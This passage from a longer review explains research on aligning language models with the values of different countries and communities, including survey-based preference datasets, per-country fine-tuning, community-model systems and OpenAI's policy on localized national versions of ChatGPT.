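This figure leaves out every choice of the default answer, which was itself an ordinary model answer, so it doesn't measure the share of people whom the models satisfy. Americans picked the default 61% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from random choice among four answers. Including default choices moved people's scores toward self-expression, although a significant portion of people in every country still leaned toward survival values. Chance could also account for much of the 41%. The random choosers in the earlier example would score at least 0.5 on both dimensions 42% of the time,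 so random choice would produce about the same result if the models' lowest scores were near 0.5.

The contrast between varied people and uniform models comes partly from how the scores were calculated, not only from their values. Each model's score averaged its answers to all the relevant prompts, while a person's score averaged a handful of choices, so the models' scores would have varied less even if the models had chosen exactly as people do. But averaging cannot explain why the models' scores were so far to one side.

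The language of the prompt also affected the models' answers. In French, Italian and Portuguese, the models mostly stayed in the same quadrant, with more scatter. In Hindi, some shifted toward traditional and survival values. Two people in Delhi could get answers with different slants because one writes in Hindi and the other in English, even if they share the same values.

All 21 models date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since replaced them. The 41% figure comes from those models, and current ones may lean differently.

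### Offering people a real choice

A one-sided set of models also causes a problem when developers use them to collect preference data. Usually a model writes the competing answers independently of one another. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like an answer that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If every answer is secular, someone who wanted a faith-based answer has to pick a secular one, and the data don't show their preference. Training a separate model on that person's community would not help, because its members would also have had only secular answers to choose from.

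The researchers measured how often a set of four answers included at least one that expressed a given value. Averaged across models, 15% of sets included a traditional answer and 30% included a survival answer. Checking each prompt separately avoids the problems with averaged scores. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, did not reliably help. Asked to chat with someone who was procrastinating, GPT-4o began all four independent answers with "Of course!" and asked what was on the person's mind.

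The study's remedy is negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of answer in a set makes another of the same kind less likely. The method needs only a prompt that tells one model to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values," and the model writes all four at once. GPT-4o's answers to the procrastinator then ranged from encouraging a break to suggesting five minutes of work. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival answer from 30% to 53%.

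If each independent answer has the same chance p of being traditional, a set of four includes at least one traditional answer with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁴. A result of 15% implies that p is about 4%. At that rate, a developer would need 23 independent answers per prompt to reach 60%, far more than a person could comfortably compare.

To test whether better choices lead to better training, the researchers took prompts from PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values and other topics that Kirk and colleagues published in 2024. They prepared three sets of candidate answers, had GPT-4o pick the answer closest to a target value, and trained Llama models on its picks. GPT-4o then judged whether the trained model's answers expressed the value more than the original model's did. A win rate of 50% means no change. The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B after supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

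| Target value | One model, independent answers | 21 models, independent answers | One model, negatively correlated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 51% | 52% | 64% |
| Traditional | 50% | 53% | 82% |
| Self-expression | 59% | 62% | 87% |
| Survival | 58% | 60% | 85% |

Drawing on 21 models barely helped, because they all tended to give the same kinds of answers, and DPO learns little about values from a pair of answers that express the same ones. One model told to vary its answers did much better. Putting ten preferred answers in the prompt instead of training the model worked less well. For survival values, the smaller Llama 3.1 8B won only 43% of comparisons when using negatively correlated examples, against 49% when using examples from the 21 models.

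GPT-4o chose the training answers and graded the results, and no human judged the trained models. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn a value when the data express it clearly, but not that people who hold the value would like its answers. Some of the answers read like caricatures. Models trained toward traditional values began their gardening advice with "For the Traditionalist" or "For the spiritual and philosophical gardener", and the latter answer suggested a labyrinth. Zhang and colleagues do not recommend deploying models trained solely toward one of these values.

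### The Community Alignment dataset

The researchers then used negatively correlated sampling to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are not in English. In the first turn of each conversation, annotators chose among three deliberately varied answers and one default. The instructions for writing the varied answers now ruled out openings such as "As a X".

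For each of 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same answers, so researchers can measure how much members of a group disagree. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, while the survey had 20 choices per person. With that many comparisons, researchers could test whether individuals choose consistently and whether the scores still form a single peak when they are less noisy.

The annotators are much less representative than the survey participants. In India, 69% were men and about 82% had completed post-secondary education. The instructions were in English, so every annotator needed to know some. People over 55 often struggled with the software and needed help by video call. The researchers selected a subset of 2,215 people that is roughly balanced on age, gender and ethnicity, but they could not balance it on education. A developer who trained a "Brazilian" model on this subset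 would fit it to a group in which about 73% had completed post-secondary education and everyone knew some English.

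## Models adapted to a country

The annotators of Community Alignment came from only five countries and were not representative of those countries' populations. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) built a preference dataset without recruiting annotators. They took answers that representative samples had already given to a values survey and used language models to turn them into preference pairs.

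### From survey answers to preference pairs

The answers come from the Integrated Values Survey, which combines the World Values Survey with the European Values Study and covers 156,658 people in 92 countries. The researchers kept 41 of its 59 groups of questions, those about how people ought to behave or which goals are worth pursuing, such as whether children should be obedient. They dropped questions about the state of the world, such as whether elections are fair, and about personal faith, such as belief in God. This leaves out religiosity, one of the largest differences between countries.

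The researchers drew 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, with a mix of sex, age and education that matched the national population. They gave a language model one respondent's demographic details and answers to one group of questions at a time. The model wrote five requests for advice that this person might send to a chatbot, each with one reply the person would presumably prefer and one they would presumably reject. A second prompt expanded the replies to a chatbot's usual length and style. The 41 groups of questions yield up to 205 pairs of replies per respondent and 20,500 per country, all in English.

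In one pair, a factory worker asks whether to join an unofficial strike after two accidents in a month. The preferred answer advises against the strike and recommends reporting the danger through official channels. The language model inferred this advice from survey answers, and no respondent saw it. Because the model's instructions were to "take sides", a mild survey answer could become a forceful argument. The researchers checked 50 pairs by hand and judged 98% of them faithful to the respondent's answers, but they also found errors, such as a mention of a cannabis shop in Japan.

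To see whether national differences survived in the generated pairs, the researchers trained a classifier to guess which of five countries a respondent came from. It was right 89% of the time with the original survey answers and 78% with the generated pairs, compared with 20% by chance. The spread of values within each country was also almost unchanged. The two results are compatible because small differences between countries add up over dozens of answers.

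Small minorities may be missing from the data. A random sample of 100 people has a 13% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 2% of the population. The researchers matched their samples to each country on sex, age and education, but not on religion, ethnicity or language.

### Training and testing one model per country

Agarwal and colleagues used DPO to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024. They trained separate versions for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe, each only on pairs from that country's respondents. Most of the generated requests mention personal details such as age or job, so a model could in principle learn that different kinds of people want different advice. When a request contains no such details, the model can only favor the answers that most of the 100 respondents preferred.

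The researchers tested the models against a different survey, GLOBE, which scored 62 societies on nine cultural dimensions. Performance orientation, for example, is the degree to which a society rewards achievement. The test consists of 900 everyday dilemmas, 100 per dimension, such as whether a company should pay equal bonuses or reward merit. GPT-5 Mini scored each of a model's answers from 1 to 7. The researchers averaged the 100 scores on each dimension and compared the averages with the country's GLOBE scores:

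error = (1/9) Σ |model's average score − country's score|

The sum has one term for each dimension. Training cut the error by between 15.7% (Japan) and 27.7% (India). Telling the original model which country the user came from cut it by 1.4% to 6.3%, a reduction that could be due to chance. Putting the country's GLOBE scores in the prompt did not reliably help either, although those scores were the answers to the test. Current models are far more capable than Llama 3.1 8B and may follow such prompts better.

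For India, the researchers also tried training data generated from invented Indian personas instead of survey answers.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Error against India's GLOBE profile | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.304 | |
| Trained on about 5,000 pairs from invented personas | 1.213 | −7.0% |
| Trained on 5,000 pairs from survey answers | 1.069 | −18.1% |
| Trained on all the Indian survey pairs | 0.943 | −27.7% |

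Real answers therefore contained information that a language model's representation of Indians lacked. Community Alignment supplied more pairs for both countries, but training on it helped moderately for India and did not help for Brazil.

GLOBE is an odd measure of a national population because its scores come from about 17,300 middle managers, roughly 280 per society, who are likely to differ from farm workers, pensioners and the unemployed. If a country's managers are more competitive than their compatriots, a model that represented the whole population perfectly would still show an error. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but chose GLOBE because a test with different people and questions shows whether the training generalizes.

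The target is also an average. A country's score of 4 on a dimension could mean that everybody is neutral or that half the people score 1 and half score 7. A model that always gave neutral answers would have no error in either case.

### How much of the change was national

After training, the five models were still much more alike than the five countries. The average distance between two countries' GLOBE profiles is 0.494, on the same scale as the error in the table, while the average between two trained models was 0.089, or 18% as much. The researchers blame the training method more than the data, because fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone kept 23% of the differences after one pass through the data and 30% after two.

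Much of the improvement also seems to have had little to do with the particular country. Another country's model that differed from the Indian model by the average 0.089 would have an error of at most 0.943 + 0.089 = 1.032 against India's profile. That is still 21% lower than the original model's error, compared with 27.7% for the Indian model. The training seems to have moved all five models in a similar direction, away from tendencies of the original model that fit none of these countries well. In an extra test on two Qwen models, the researchers chose Brazil because its profile is further from the global average than India's, so a general shift would help less. The error fell by only 6% to 7%, though they had not adjusted the training settings for those models.

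The 176 evaluators from India, Brazil and Japan also judged which answer was "more typical of values commonly held in" their country, without knowing which model had written it. They saw dilemmas on which the models' automated scores differed most. They picked the trained model's answer over the original's 72% of the time in India, 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil, though the Brazilian result could be chance. Against a model trained on Community Alignment, the figures were 62% in India and 52% in Brazil. Asking Indians to compare the Indian model with the Japanese one would have shown more directly whether the training captured anything specifically Indian.

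The evaluators were mostly young men. Of the 68 Indians, 53 were men and 52 were under 30. The reported results reflect the evaluators' judgments of their country, not their own preferences. One Japanese evaluator wrote that Japanese society emphasizes harmony but that they personally cared more about individual expression. The researchers asked separately which answer matched the evaluators' own values, but set those judgments aside because the sample was too small to estimate a country's values. The results therefore show that the answers fit people's picture of their country, which stereotyped answers could also do.

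### DVMap and the people who disagree

One response to disagreement within countries is to use smaller groups. In *DVMap*, Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026) found that a person's religion, income or occupation can predict answers in some areas of life much better than country does. They described each respondent to the World Values Survey with a demographic profile of eleven traits: country, gender, age, marital status, parenthood, income, occupation, type of work, education, religion and language. They trained models to predict a respondent's answer from this profile.

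They wanted only profiles whose members agree. For each profile and question, they calculated the Shannon entropy of the answers:

H = −Σ p_k log p_k

Here p_k is the share of people with that profile who chose option k. H is zero only when everyone chose the same option, and the researchers discarded every combination of profile and question where H was above zero. For example, if two people with the same profile say that most people can be trusted and a third says they can't, the model is never given that question with that profile. The filter removed about 9% of the data and left 56,152 examples from ten countries.

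Most of the remaining "consensus" comes from profiles with only one respondent, who always agrees with themselves. Only 32.8% of the samples shared a profile with anyone else. If both percentages refer to the same set of samples, about three quarters of the samples that passed the filter came from people with unique profiles. Some of the rest agreed by chance, since two people who answer at random from three options match a third of the time. Adding traits makes this worse. With enough traits, every profile would contain one person and every question would pass the filter, without making anyone's values easier to predict.

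Disagreement therefore persists among people with similar profiles, and the training method pushes the model toward the most common answer. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same question, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. In DVMap, an answer receives the main reward only if it exactly matches the respondent's. Suppose 60% of similar people agree with a statement and 40% disagree. A model that always predicts "agree" receives an average reward of 0.60, while one that predicts "agree" 60% of the time and "disagree" 40% of the time receives 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, so training favors leaving out the minority's answer.

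The trained eight-billion-parameter model correctly predicted 48.6% of answers for profiles it had not seen, about the same as an unadapted GPT-4o (48.5%) and more than the larger DeepSeek-v3.2 (45.1%). It still got more than half the answers wrong, even though the test questions came from the filtered data. Accuracy was lowest on the most contested questions, with a correlation of −0.86 between accuracy and the spread of answers. A smaller model reached 47.9% accuracy when trained with the filter, compared with 46.5% when trained on each profile's majority answer.

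Finer groups can also replace one generalization with another. In an example from the paper, a highly educated, non-religious Chinese woman is asked how important it is to make her parents proud. The untrained model infers from her education and lack of religion that she rejects family expectations. DVMap predicts her answer correctly, reasoning that Confucian culture lets her combine independence with honoring her parents. But it would make the same prediction for a Chinese woman with the same traits who did reject those expectations. Zhu and colleagues concede that their profiles represent "Sociological Roles" and not individuals with their own personalities and experiences.

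### The case for national versions

National versions have practical uses that do not depend on people sharing values. A tenant who asks about eviction needs the law of the country they live in, and a student revising for an exam needs that country's syllabus. Many people would also like to talk to a chatbot in their own dialect. OpenAI argues in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) that few countries can develop a leading model themselves, so most will have to adapt one. It reports that governments want systems they can help build, not only translations.

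Existing models also fit some populations better than others. The models that Wightman and colleagues tested matched Swedes best and Bulgarians worst, and nearly all the models that Zhang and colleagues studied leaned toward secular and self-expression values. Training a model in another language may not correct this. Developers have built regional models such as Nanda for Hindi and Jais for Arabic, but Agarwal and colleagues cite earlier tests in which regional models still reflected American values even though they had learned the local language.

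The case for adapting a model to a country is stronger for laws and curricula than for values. Legislatures and education ministries have the authority to set laws and curricula, and anyone can check a chatbot's answer against the published text. No institution has comparable authority over what residents value, and there is no official text to check an answer against.

### What OpenAI lets a national version change

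OpenAI offers adapted systems through its OpenAI for Countries program. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, limits this adaptation. The document ranks instructions at five levels: root, system, developer, user and guideline. Guidelines are defaults, such as avoiding swear words, that a model may drop when the context calls for it. In consumer products, localization may override guidelines but nothing at a higher level, except to comply with the law.

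Some of the commitments bind OpenAI everywhere, and others only in products that it offers directly to the public.

| Commitment | ChatGPT and other consumer products | Organizations' ChatGPT subscriptions and other developers' products |
|---|---|---|
| No help with severe harms, including persecution and mass surveillance | Required | Required |
| No targeted or scaled manipulation, exclusion or weakening of civic participation | Required | Required |
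| Protection of users' privacy | Required | Required |
| Easy access to reliable safety-critical information | Required | Encouraged |
| Openness about important rules that shape the answers | Required | Encouraged |
| Limits on what localization may override | Required | Encouraged |

The principle most relevant to national values is objectivity. OpenAI promises that localization in its consumer products may change language or tone but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". If ChatGPT has to leave something out by law, it will say in each affected answer what kind of information is missing and why. It will also identify any information it adds.

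The exception for legal compliance gives governments considerable power, because they write the laws. A notice is better than silent censorship, because users then know that they could look elsewhere. But they still do not get the missing information, and the people most affected will often be those the law already disadvantages.

#### The Estonian student pilot

In February 2026, OpenAI was testing a localized ChatGPT for students in Estonia. The pilot was part of ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's edition for educational institutions, and incorporated local curricula and teaching methods. In this case it is fairly clear who speaks for the country, because Estonia already has public institutions that decide what schools teach.

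The pilot can still raise disputes about values. Estonia has a large Russian-speaking minority, and its members may disagree with other Estonians about the language of instruction or the history of the Soviet period. A localized tutor would follow the curriculum's position on these matters when answering students' private questions. Students can usually use the ordinary ChatGPT at home, but they have less choice about the tool their school sets for an assignment. If ChatGPT Edu counts as an organization's subscription, the Model Spec only encourages schools to follow the limits on localization.

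#### The planned Emirati version

On the day OpenAI published its localization policy, the news site Semafor reported that the company was working on a version of ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates with G42, an AI conglomerate in Abu Dhabi (Albergotti, 2026, *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*). People familiar with the project said developers would fine-tune ChatGPT to use the local Arabic dialect and accommodate the country's political outlook and speech restrictions. One unnamed person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's.

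OpenAI officials told Albergotti that the version was for the government's own use. The global ChatGPT would remain available to residents, with notices where Emirati law restricts an answer. OpenAI had already announced in *Introducing Stargate UAE* that the UAE would be the first country to enable ChatGPT nationwide. Residents would therefore have another version for private use, though it would still be subject to the country's legal restrictions. An official who had to use the government version at work would have less choice, as would a resident whose application that official was handling.

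The royal family has ties to both sides of the project. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who chairs G42, is the president's brother and the government's national security adviser. MGX, an investment company backed by G42, bought shares in OpenAI in October 2025. In this arrangement, the country's rulers and their business partners speak for it. Foreign nationals, who make up most of the UAE's population, have no evident say, and neither do Emirati critics of the monarchy.

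A political line would conflict with OpenAI's promise of objectivity if it changed which facts the chatbot presented. But that promise covers consumer products, and a government system might not be one. The ban on scaled manipulation would still apply, but it may or may not cover a chatbot that favors a ruling family's positions, depending on how OpenAI interprets "manipulation".

OpenAI's more recent work in Abu Dhabi has a different emphasis. In November 2026, OpenAI signed four agreements there covering government, energy and investment, according to *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (Gulf News, 2026), whose text came from the Emirati state news agency. One is a five-year agreement with Inception42, a subsidiary of G42. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that this deal will bring OpenAI's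 models to businesses and schools. The Gulf News article does not mention a ChatGPT tuned to the country's politics, so the reported agreements do not show whether OpenAI has delivered that version, dropped it or is still working on it.

One of the November projects shows how a country can adapt AI without trying to make it represent national values. Abu Dhabi's government is converting some of its regulations into a form that AI systems can read, starting with food imports. The system helps officials check applications for permits and certificates, links each assessment to the governing rule, and leaves the final decision to an official. Importers who disagree with an assessment can point to the rule, which residents can't do when they disagree with a chatbot's account of Emirati values.

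### Humain Chat and Islamic values

Saudi Arabia chose the more expensive option of building its own model. HUMAIN, a company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, released Humain Chat in August 2025. The app runs on ALLAM 34B, an Arabic-first model that also works in English. In its launch statement, HUMAIN (2025) described the model as "Fluent in Islamic Culture, Values and Heritage" and offered the app to more than 400 million Arabic speakers and 2 billion Muslims, whom it considered badly served by existing AI.

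Arabic speakers and Muslims are very different audiences. Even if every Arabic speaker were Muslim, about four in five Muslims would not speak Arabic. Muslims also belong to Sunni and Shia branches and follow several schools of law, which disagree about matters such as prayer, divorce and inheritance. A chatbot asked about one of these matters can describe the disagreement or choose one school's ruling. Both answers could count as fluent in Islamic values, so a Shia user in Saudi Arabia cannot tell from that description whether the app will treat their practice as normal, a minority view or an error.

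In its statement, HUMAIN reports that more than 600 "domain experts" and 250 evaluators helped refine the model, but it does not say who they were or how it chose them. A panel of Saudi religious scholars would probably produce a different model from a panel of teachers, doctors and lawyers from across the Arab world. If the evaluators disagreed as much as the German and American raters in Ali and colleagues' study, the way the company settled their disagreements would also affect the model.

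According to HUMAIN, the Canadian AI developer Cohere confirmed that ALLAM 34B was the most advanced Arabic model built in the Arab world, based on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. MMLU does not measure values, so a model could score highly on it and still give answers that Saudis find foreign, as in the earlier tests of regional models. The methods in PLURAL could help researchers check this by putting dilemmas to Humain Chat and comparing its answers with survey data from Saudi Arabia, and with answers from Shia citizens, women and foreign workers as separate groups.

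The launch statement lists features such as web search, speech input in several dialects and switching between Arabic and English, but mentions no setting for choosing a different religious or political standpoint. Users who dislike the app's values would have to change them through prompts, if the model allows it, or use another company's chatbot.

### Who defines a nation's values

Governments, experts and survey respondents can all claim to speak for a country. A government can speak for it in treaties, but many residents may oppose the government, and they may be unable to say so where the law restricts speech. Experts may understand a tradition better than most of its followers but practise it differently from them. A model that follows the government or the experts would match the expectations that a society places on its members, which is how Schwartz later viewed culture, more closely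 than it would match the members' own values.

A representative survey is the best evidence of what residents think, because they answer for themselves. But combining their answers into one national position can produce a set of views that few residents hold. If 70% of a country's people side with the majority on each of five unrelated questions, only 17% side with it on all five. With ten questions, the share falls to 3%. Real attitudes are related, which raises these figures, but most people, not only religious and ethnic minorities, will still disagree about something with a model that always takes the majority's side.

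Surveys also record majority support for restricting other people's lives. If a respondent said that men have more right to a job than women, the PLURAL pipeline generated answers defending that position. Agarwal and colleagues designed it this way to avoid imposing their own values on the data. But in their tests, the trained models' scores on gender egalitarianism hardly moved toward the countries' scores. The researchers suggest that the original model's safety training may have limited the change, and ask whether overcoming this effect would be faithful representation or would reproduce a harmful bias. If a woman asked a more representative national chatbot whether to apply for a promotion, it could advise her to leave the job to a man, even if she and many other women in her country disagree.

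## Modular Pluralism and its community models

A single national model has to favor one side on questions that divide the country. *Modular Pluralism* (Feng, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that can represent each side separately by combining one large general model with several small community models, each fine-tuned on one community's text. An earlier project, CommunityLM, trained two such models, one for each main American party. The large model can be a commercial chatbot that outsiders cannot retrain, because the system needs only its answers and the probabilities it assigns to them.

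When a user asks a question, each community model writes a comment on it. The large model then uses the comments in one of three ways, depending on whether the aim is Overton, steerable or distributional pluralism.

### One question, three kinds of answer

One of the paper's examples is whether to take down 4chan, an anonymous message board known for harassment and conspiracy theories. Six community models generated comments. One comment was that a private platform's owners may remove what they like, another was that closure would violate free speech, and a third was that it could drive users to more hidden places.

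For an Overton answer, the large model summarizes all six comments. Its answer about 4chan was that closing the site could reduce harmful content but raised concerns about free speech and might push users toward sites with less moderation.

For a steerable answer, the user names a value or a group. The large model selects the comment that best reflects it, then answers using only that comment as guidance. If the value were free speech, the model would presumably select the comment describing closure as a violation and argue against taking the site down.

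For a distributional answer, the large model answers a multiple-choice question six times, reading a different comment each time. The system then averages the six sets of probabilities:

d = Σ w_i d_i

Here d_i is the distribution of answers after reading community i's comment, and w_i is that community's weight. Suppose three of the comments led the model to assign 70% to closing 4chan and the other three led it to assign 20%. With equal weights, the system would report 45% support. The weights could instead match shares of a population, such as the proportions of registered Democrats, Republicans and independents, but the researchers kept them equal by default.

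It is hard to tell which community produced each of the published comments about 4chan. Several weigh both sides, as an ordinary chatbot would. The large model also changes the comments it receives. Across the paper's tests, only about half of the comments were reflected in the final answer, and about a third of the answer's sentences contained something that no community model had written. A reader of the final answer cannot tell which community holds which view, or whether any community holds it. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) instead proposes showing users the different perspectives as separate voices that they can challenge.

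### The six corpora and who chose them

The researchers reused six collections of text from an earlier project that Shangbin Feng also led. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) compiled them for *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* to test whether politically slanted training text makes models worse at detecting hate speech and misinformation. They did not intend the collections to represent communities.

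| Community models | Training text | Who decided what belonged |
|---|---|---|
| Left, center and right news | Articles from a dataset called POLITICS | AllSides, a company that rates the political leaning of news outlets |
| Left and right Reddit | Posts from partisan subreddits | Shen and Rose, who had listed such subreddits in 2021 |
| Center Reddit | Posts from subreddits that are not about politics | Feng and colleagues |

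A "center" news outlet covers politics from a position between left and right, while a "center" subreddit may be about cooking or football, and its members may hold any political views. Feng and colleagues also used a classifier to remove posts that might be hateful, which makes the models safer but misrepresents any forum where such posts were common.

It is doubtful that these texts represent the communities' members. A newspaper's readers, for example, may disagree with what its journalists write. Still, an outlet's text carries some information about its audience. In *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion*, Chu, Andreas and colleagues (2023) adapted models to news, television and radio content and used them to predict Americans' survey answers about COVID-19 and consumer confidence. The predictions were more accurate for people who followed the media closely,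 so a model trained on an outlet's text probably represents its casual readers less well.

Most people who use a forum only read it. Suppose 10% of members post, and 80% of those support some policy, but only half of the silent members do. Overall support is 53%, but a model trained on the posts would reflect 80% support.

Fine-tuning on these texts may also change a model very little. In the 2023 experiments, most shifts in political leaning were small. The clearest exception was an older model, RoBERTa. After training on left-leaning subreddits, it moved from 2.97 to −3.03 on a social scale running from −10 (liberal) to 10 (conservative).

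### What the 2024 tests found

The main tests used models that their developers replaced long ago. For two of them, LLaMA 2 13B and GPT-3.5, the table compares the chat version alone with the same model inside Modular Pluralism.

| Test | Measure | LLaMA 2 13B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering to a value (Value Kaleidoscope) | Average accuracy across "support", "oppose" and "either" | 33.0% → 56.0% | 53.9% → 68.7% |
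| Steering to a US demographic group (OpinionQA) | How often the model chose the group's modal answer | 44.8% → 50.8% | 53.1% → 56.4% |
| Matching a country's answers (GlobalOpinionQA) | Jensen–Shannon distance (lower is better) | 0.322 → 0.286 | 0.435 → 0.316 |

In the Overton test, the share of relevant values that LLaMA 2 13B mentioned rose from 17% to 29%. The share fell slightly with the smaller 7B version, perhaps because that model was worse at summarizing. The demographic test does not measure disagreement within a group, because it gives credit only for the group's most common answer.

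Jensen–Shannon distance measures how far apart two distributions of answers are. If P is the survey's distribution, Q is the model's and M is the average of the two, then

distance = √[ ½ Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q/M) ]

where each sum runs over the possible answers. The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and about 0.83 when they have no answer in common. If a population splits 50/50 and a model predicts 80/20, the distance is about 0.23. The measure ignores the order of the options, so confusing "completely agree" with "mostly agree" costs as much as confusing it with "completely disagree".

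The improvement on GlobalOpinionQA was largest for the United States, at 25.8%, and smallest for Nigeria, at 9.3%. The same six models, trained on Western news and Reddit posts, supplied the comments for both countries. Some of the gain for Nigeria may therefore have come from averaging, since an average of six answers is usually less lopsided than a single one. Consistent with this, the entropy of GPT-3.5's answers to OpinionQA rose from 0.40 to 0.71. But averaging cannot explain all of the improvement. The system also brought GPT-3.5's presumed base model, which had no alignment training, closer to the survey answers on GlobalOpinionQA, even though that model's entropy on OpinionQA hardly changed.

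### Patching in a missing community

The researchers argue that the design makes gaps easy to fix, because a developer can train one more small model for a missing community and add it to the pool without changing anything else. They tested this with CultureBank, a collection of cultural knowledge from online communities, which they divided by continent. Adding an Asian model cut the distance for Japan and India by an average of 5.2%, and adding an African model cut it for Nigeria and Kenya by 6.7%. Results for other countries stayed about the same.

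These modest gains came from models of very broad communities, one of which had to represent both Japan and India. A model for a narrower group, such as Tamil Christians or Nigerian students, would need text written by members of that group, and the researchers concede that this may be hard to collect at scale. Someone would also have to decide which underrepresented communities deserve a model. The researchers also warn that hateful groups might want one.

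How much computation the community models add, relative to the large model, depends on the large model's size. The researchers estimate that six 7-billion-parameter models would add about 10% to the computation of a 405-billion-parameter model. That estimate is based only on the models' sizes, but each community model writes a whole comment even when the large model only has to produce a one-letter answer. In later tests at Amazon with a small main model, the system took 59,856 seconds on GlobalOpinionQA, about 70 times as long as prompting the model directly.

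### Several views inside each group

Each community model contributes one comment, as if its community had one view. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, tried to correct this. Their method, which they developed at Amazon, needs no community text and no survey answers to train on. For a given country and question, it works as follows:

1. A language model chooses which of education, religion and ethnicity matter for the question. Age and gender always count.
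2. The method forms every combination of these traits and estimates each group's size by multiplying the traits' shares of the population. Another prompt asks a model which combinations plausibly exist, and the method discards the rest.
3. A model invents a typical person for each group and writes up to three different opinions that such a person might hold.
4. A model answers the survey question once for each opinion. The method averages the answers within each group and then across groups.

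The average question has about 32 groups and 88 opinions per country. Wu and colleagues tested the method on GlobalOpinionQA and on VITAL, a subset about health and the environment, using four small open models. The method's Jensen–Shannon distance was 8.4% to 26.4% lower than Modular Pluralism's.

In one example, a survey asked Pakistanis whether they agreed that protecting the environment should come first even if it means less growth and fewer jobs. 30% completely agreed, 30% mostly agreed, 23% mostly disagreed and 16% completely disagreed. In the same order, Modular Pluralism predicted 24%, 50%, 9% and 17%, and Demographic Pluralism predicted 28%, 32%, 23% and 17%.

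The example also exposes a weakness in Modular Pluralism. For four of the six comments, the main model's most probable answer differed from the one given in the comment. The left Reddit model's comment, for example, ended with "completely agree", but after reading it the main model gave that answer a probability of 5% and "completely disagree" 44%. The right Reddit model began its comment by stating that it was an AI language model with no country of origin.

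Removing parts of the new method shows what produced the gains. The table gives the distances on GlobalOpinionQA, with equal weights for all groups.

| Method | Mistral 7B | Phi-3.5 | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country named in the prompt | 0.322 | 0.418 | 0.391 | 0.408 |
| Modular Pluralism | 0.329 | 0.337 | 0.355 | 0.337 |
| Demographic groups, one opinion each | 0.306 | 0.340 | 0.385 | 0.396 |
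| Several opinions, no groups | 0.302 | 0.311 | 0.306 | 0.315 |
| Demographic groups, several opinions each | 0.287 | 0.267 | 0.268 | 0.276 |

On this benchmark, using several opinions without demographic groups worked better for all four models than using groups with one opinion each. Using groups with one opinion each still worked better than naming only the country in the prompt, and using both groups and several opinions gave the lowest distances. Results on the health questions were more mixed.

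Wu and colleagues also checked the 79% of groups covered by individual survey records. With Qwen2.5, generating several opinions cut the error for groups by 29.9%, so the improvement did not come only from errors canceling out in the national average.

The invented people are still stereotyped. Several of the Pakistanis in the example are "devout" Muslims, and their opinions vary much more than their biographies. The groups are also broad, with only two age bands, 15 to 64 and 65 or over. The plausibility check discarded almost half of the combinations the population statistics allowed, and Wu and colleagues warn that the check can remove real minorities. They say the estimates should not replace surveys or consultation with the people affected.

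### Why equal weights beat population weights

Weighting all groups equally gave better results than giving larger groups more weight in seven of the eight comparisons, even though larger groups should presumably count for more if the aim is to reproduce a country's answers. The improvement was about 3% at most.

In the paper's Belgian example, the largest of 29 groups makes up 11.7% of the total and the smallest 0.016%. Weighting the groups equally gives each one 3.4% and raises the combined weight of people aged 65 or over from 24% to 45%.

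According to Wu and colleagues, this happened because predictions tended to be worse for larger groups, and weighting by size gave those predictions the most influence. They do not know why larger groups had worse predictions, but on GlobalOpinionQA in low-resource countries, the error was 13.8% higher for the largest third of groups than for the smallest third.

This explanation is weak. Even in those countries, the rank correlation between a group's size and its error was only 0.059, and in high-resource countries it was slightly negative. The researchers also measured each group's error against the whole country's answers, so a perfect prediction for a group that differs from its compatriots would still count as an error.

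A simpler explanation may be that equal weights cancel the most error, if each group's prediction contains independent random error. In the Belgian example, weighting the 29 groups by size cancels only as much error as an equal average of about 15 groups would. The population weights are also inaccurate, because they are calculated by multiplying the share of people with each trait, which assumes that education, religion and age are unrelated. Equal weights may therefore suit noisy predictions without representing a population fairly, and Wu and colleagues caution against treating them as a general rule.

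### Communities that people choose

People choose to join a forum, unlike a demographic group such as Belgian women over 65, and they can leave if they dislike its norms. This should make the remaining members more alike, but they may share an interest in tax or video games rather than a set of values.

*CommunityBench* tests how well models capture such communities. Lin and Wei gave 17 models a profile of a subreddit and asked which of about four comments its users had voted for most. DeepSeek-V3 did best, with 40% correct, and GPT-4o scored 39%. Guessing would give about 25%. Accuracy was lower for small subreddits, which a general model is most likely to neglect. These models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

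GPT-4o was much better at recognizing a community. Given a post, some comments and the votes, it identified the right subreddit 84% of the time. It kept about 92% of that accuracy without the votes, so it was mostly recognizing the topic or writing style. A model may therefore sound like a member of a community and still be unable to predict what its members prefer.

The votes are an imperfect record too, because non-members can vote and a joke may beat a sincere answer. The tests also show that a low Jensen–Shannon score does not prove understanding. DeepSeek-R1's predicted vote shares were closer to the actual shares than any other model's, by the squared version of the measure, yet it picked the most popular comment less than 10% of the time, possibly because a nearly even prediction is never very far from a divided vote.

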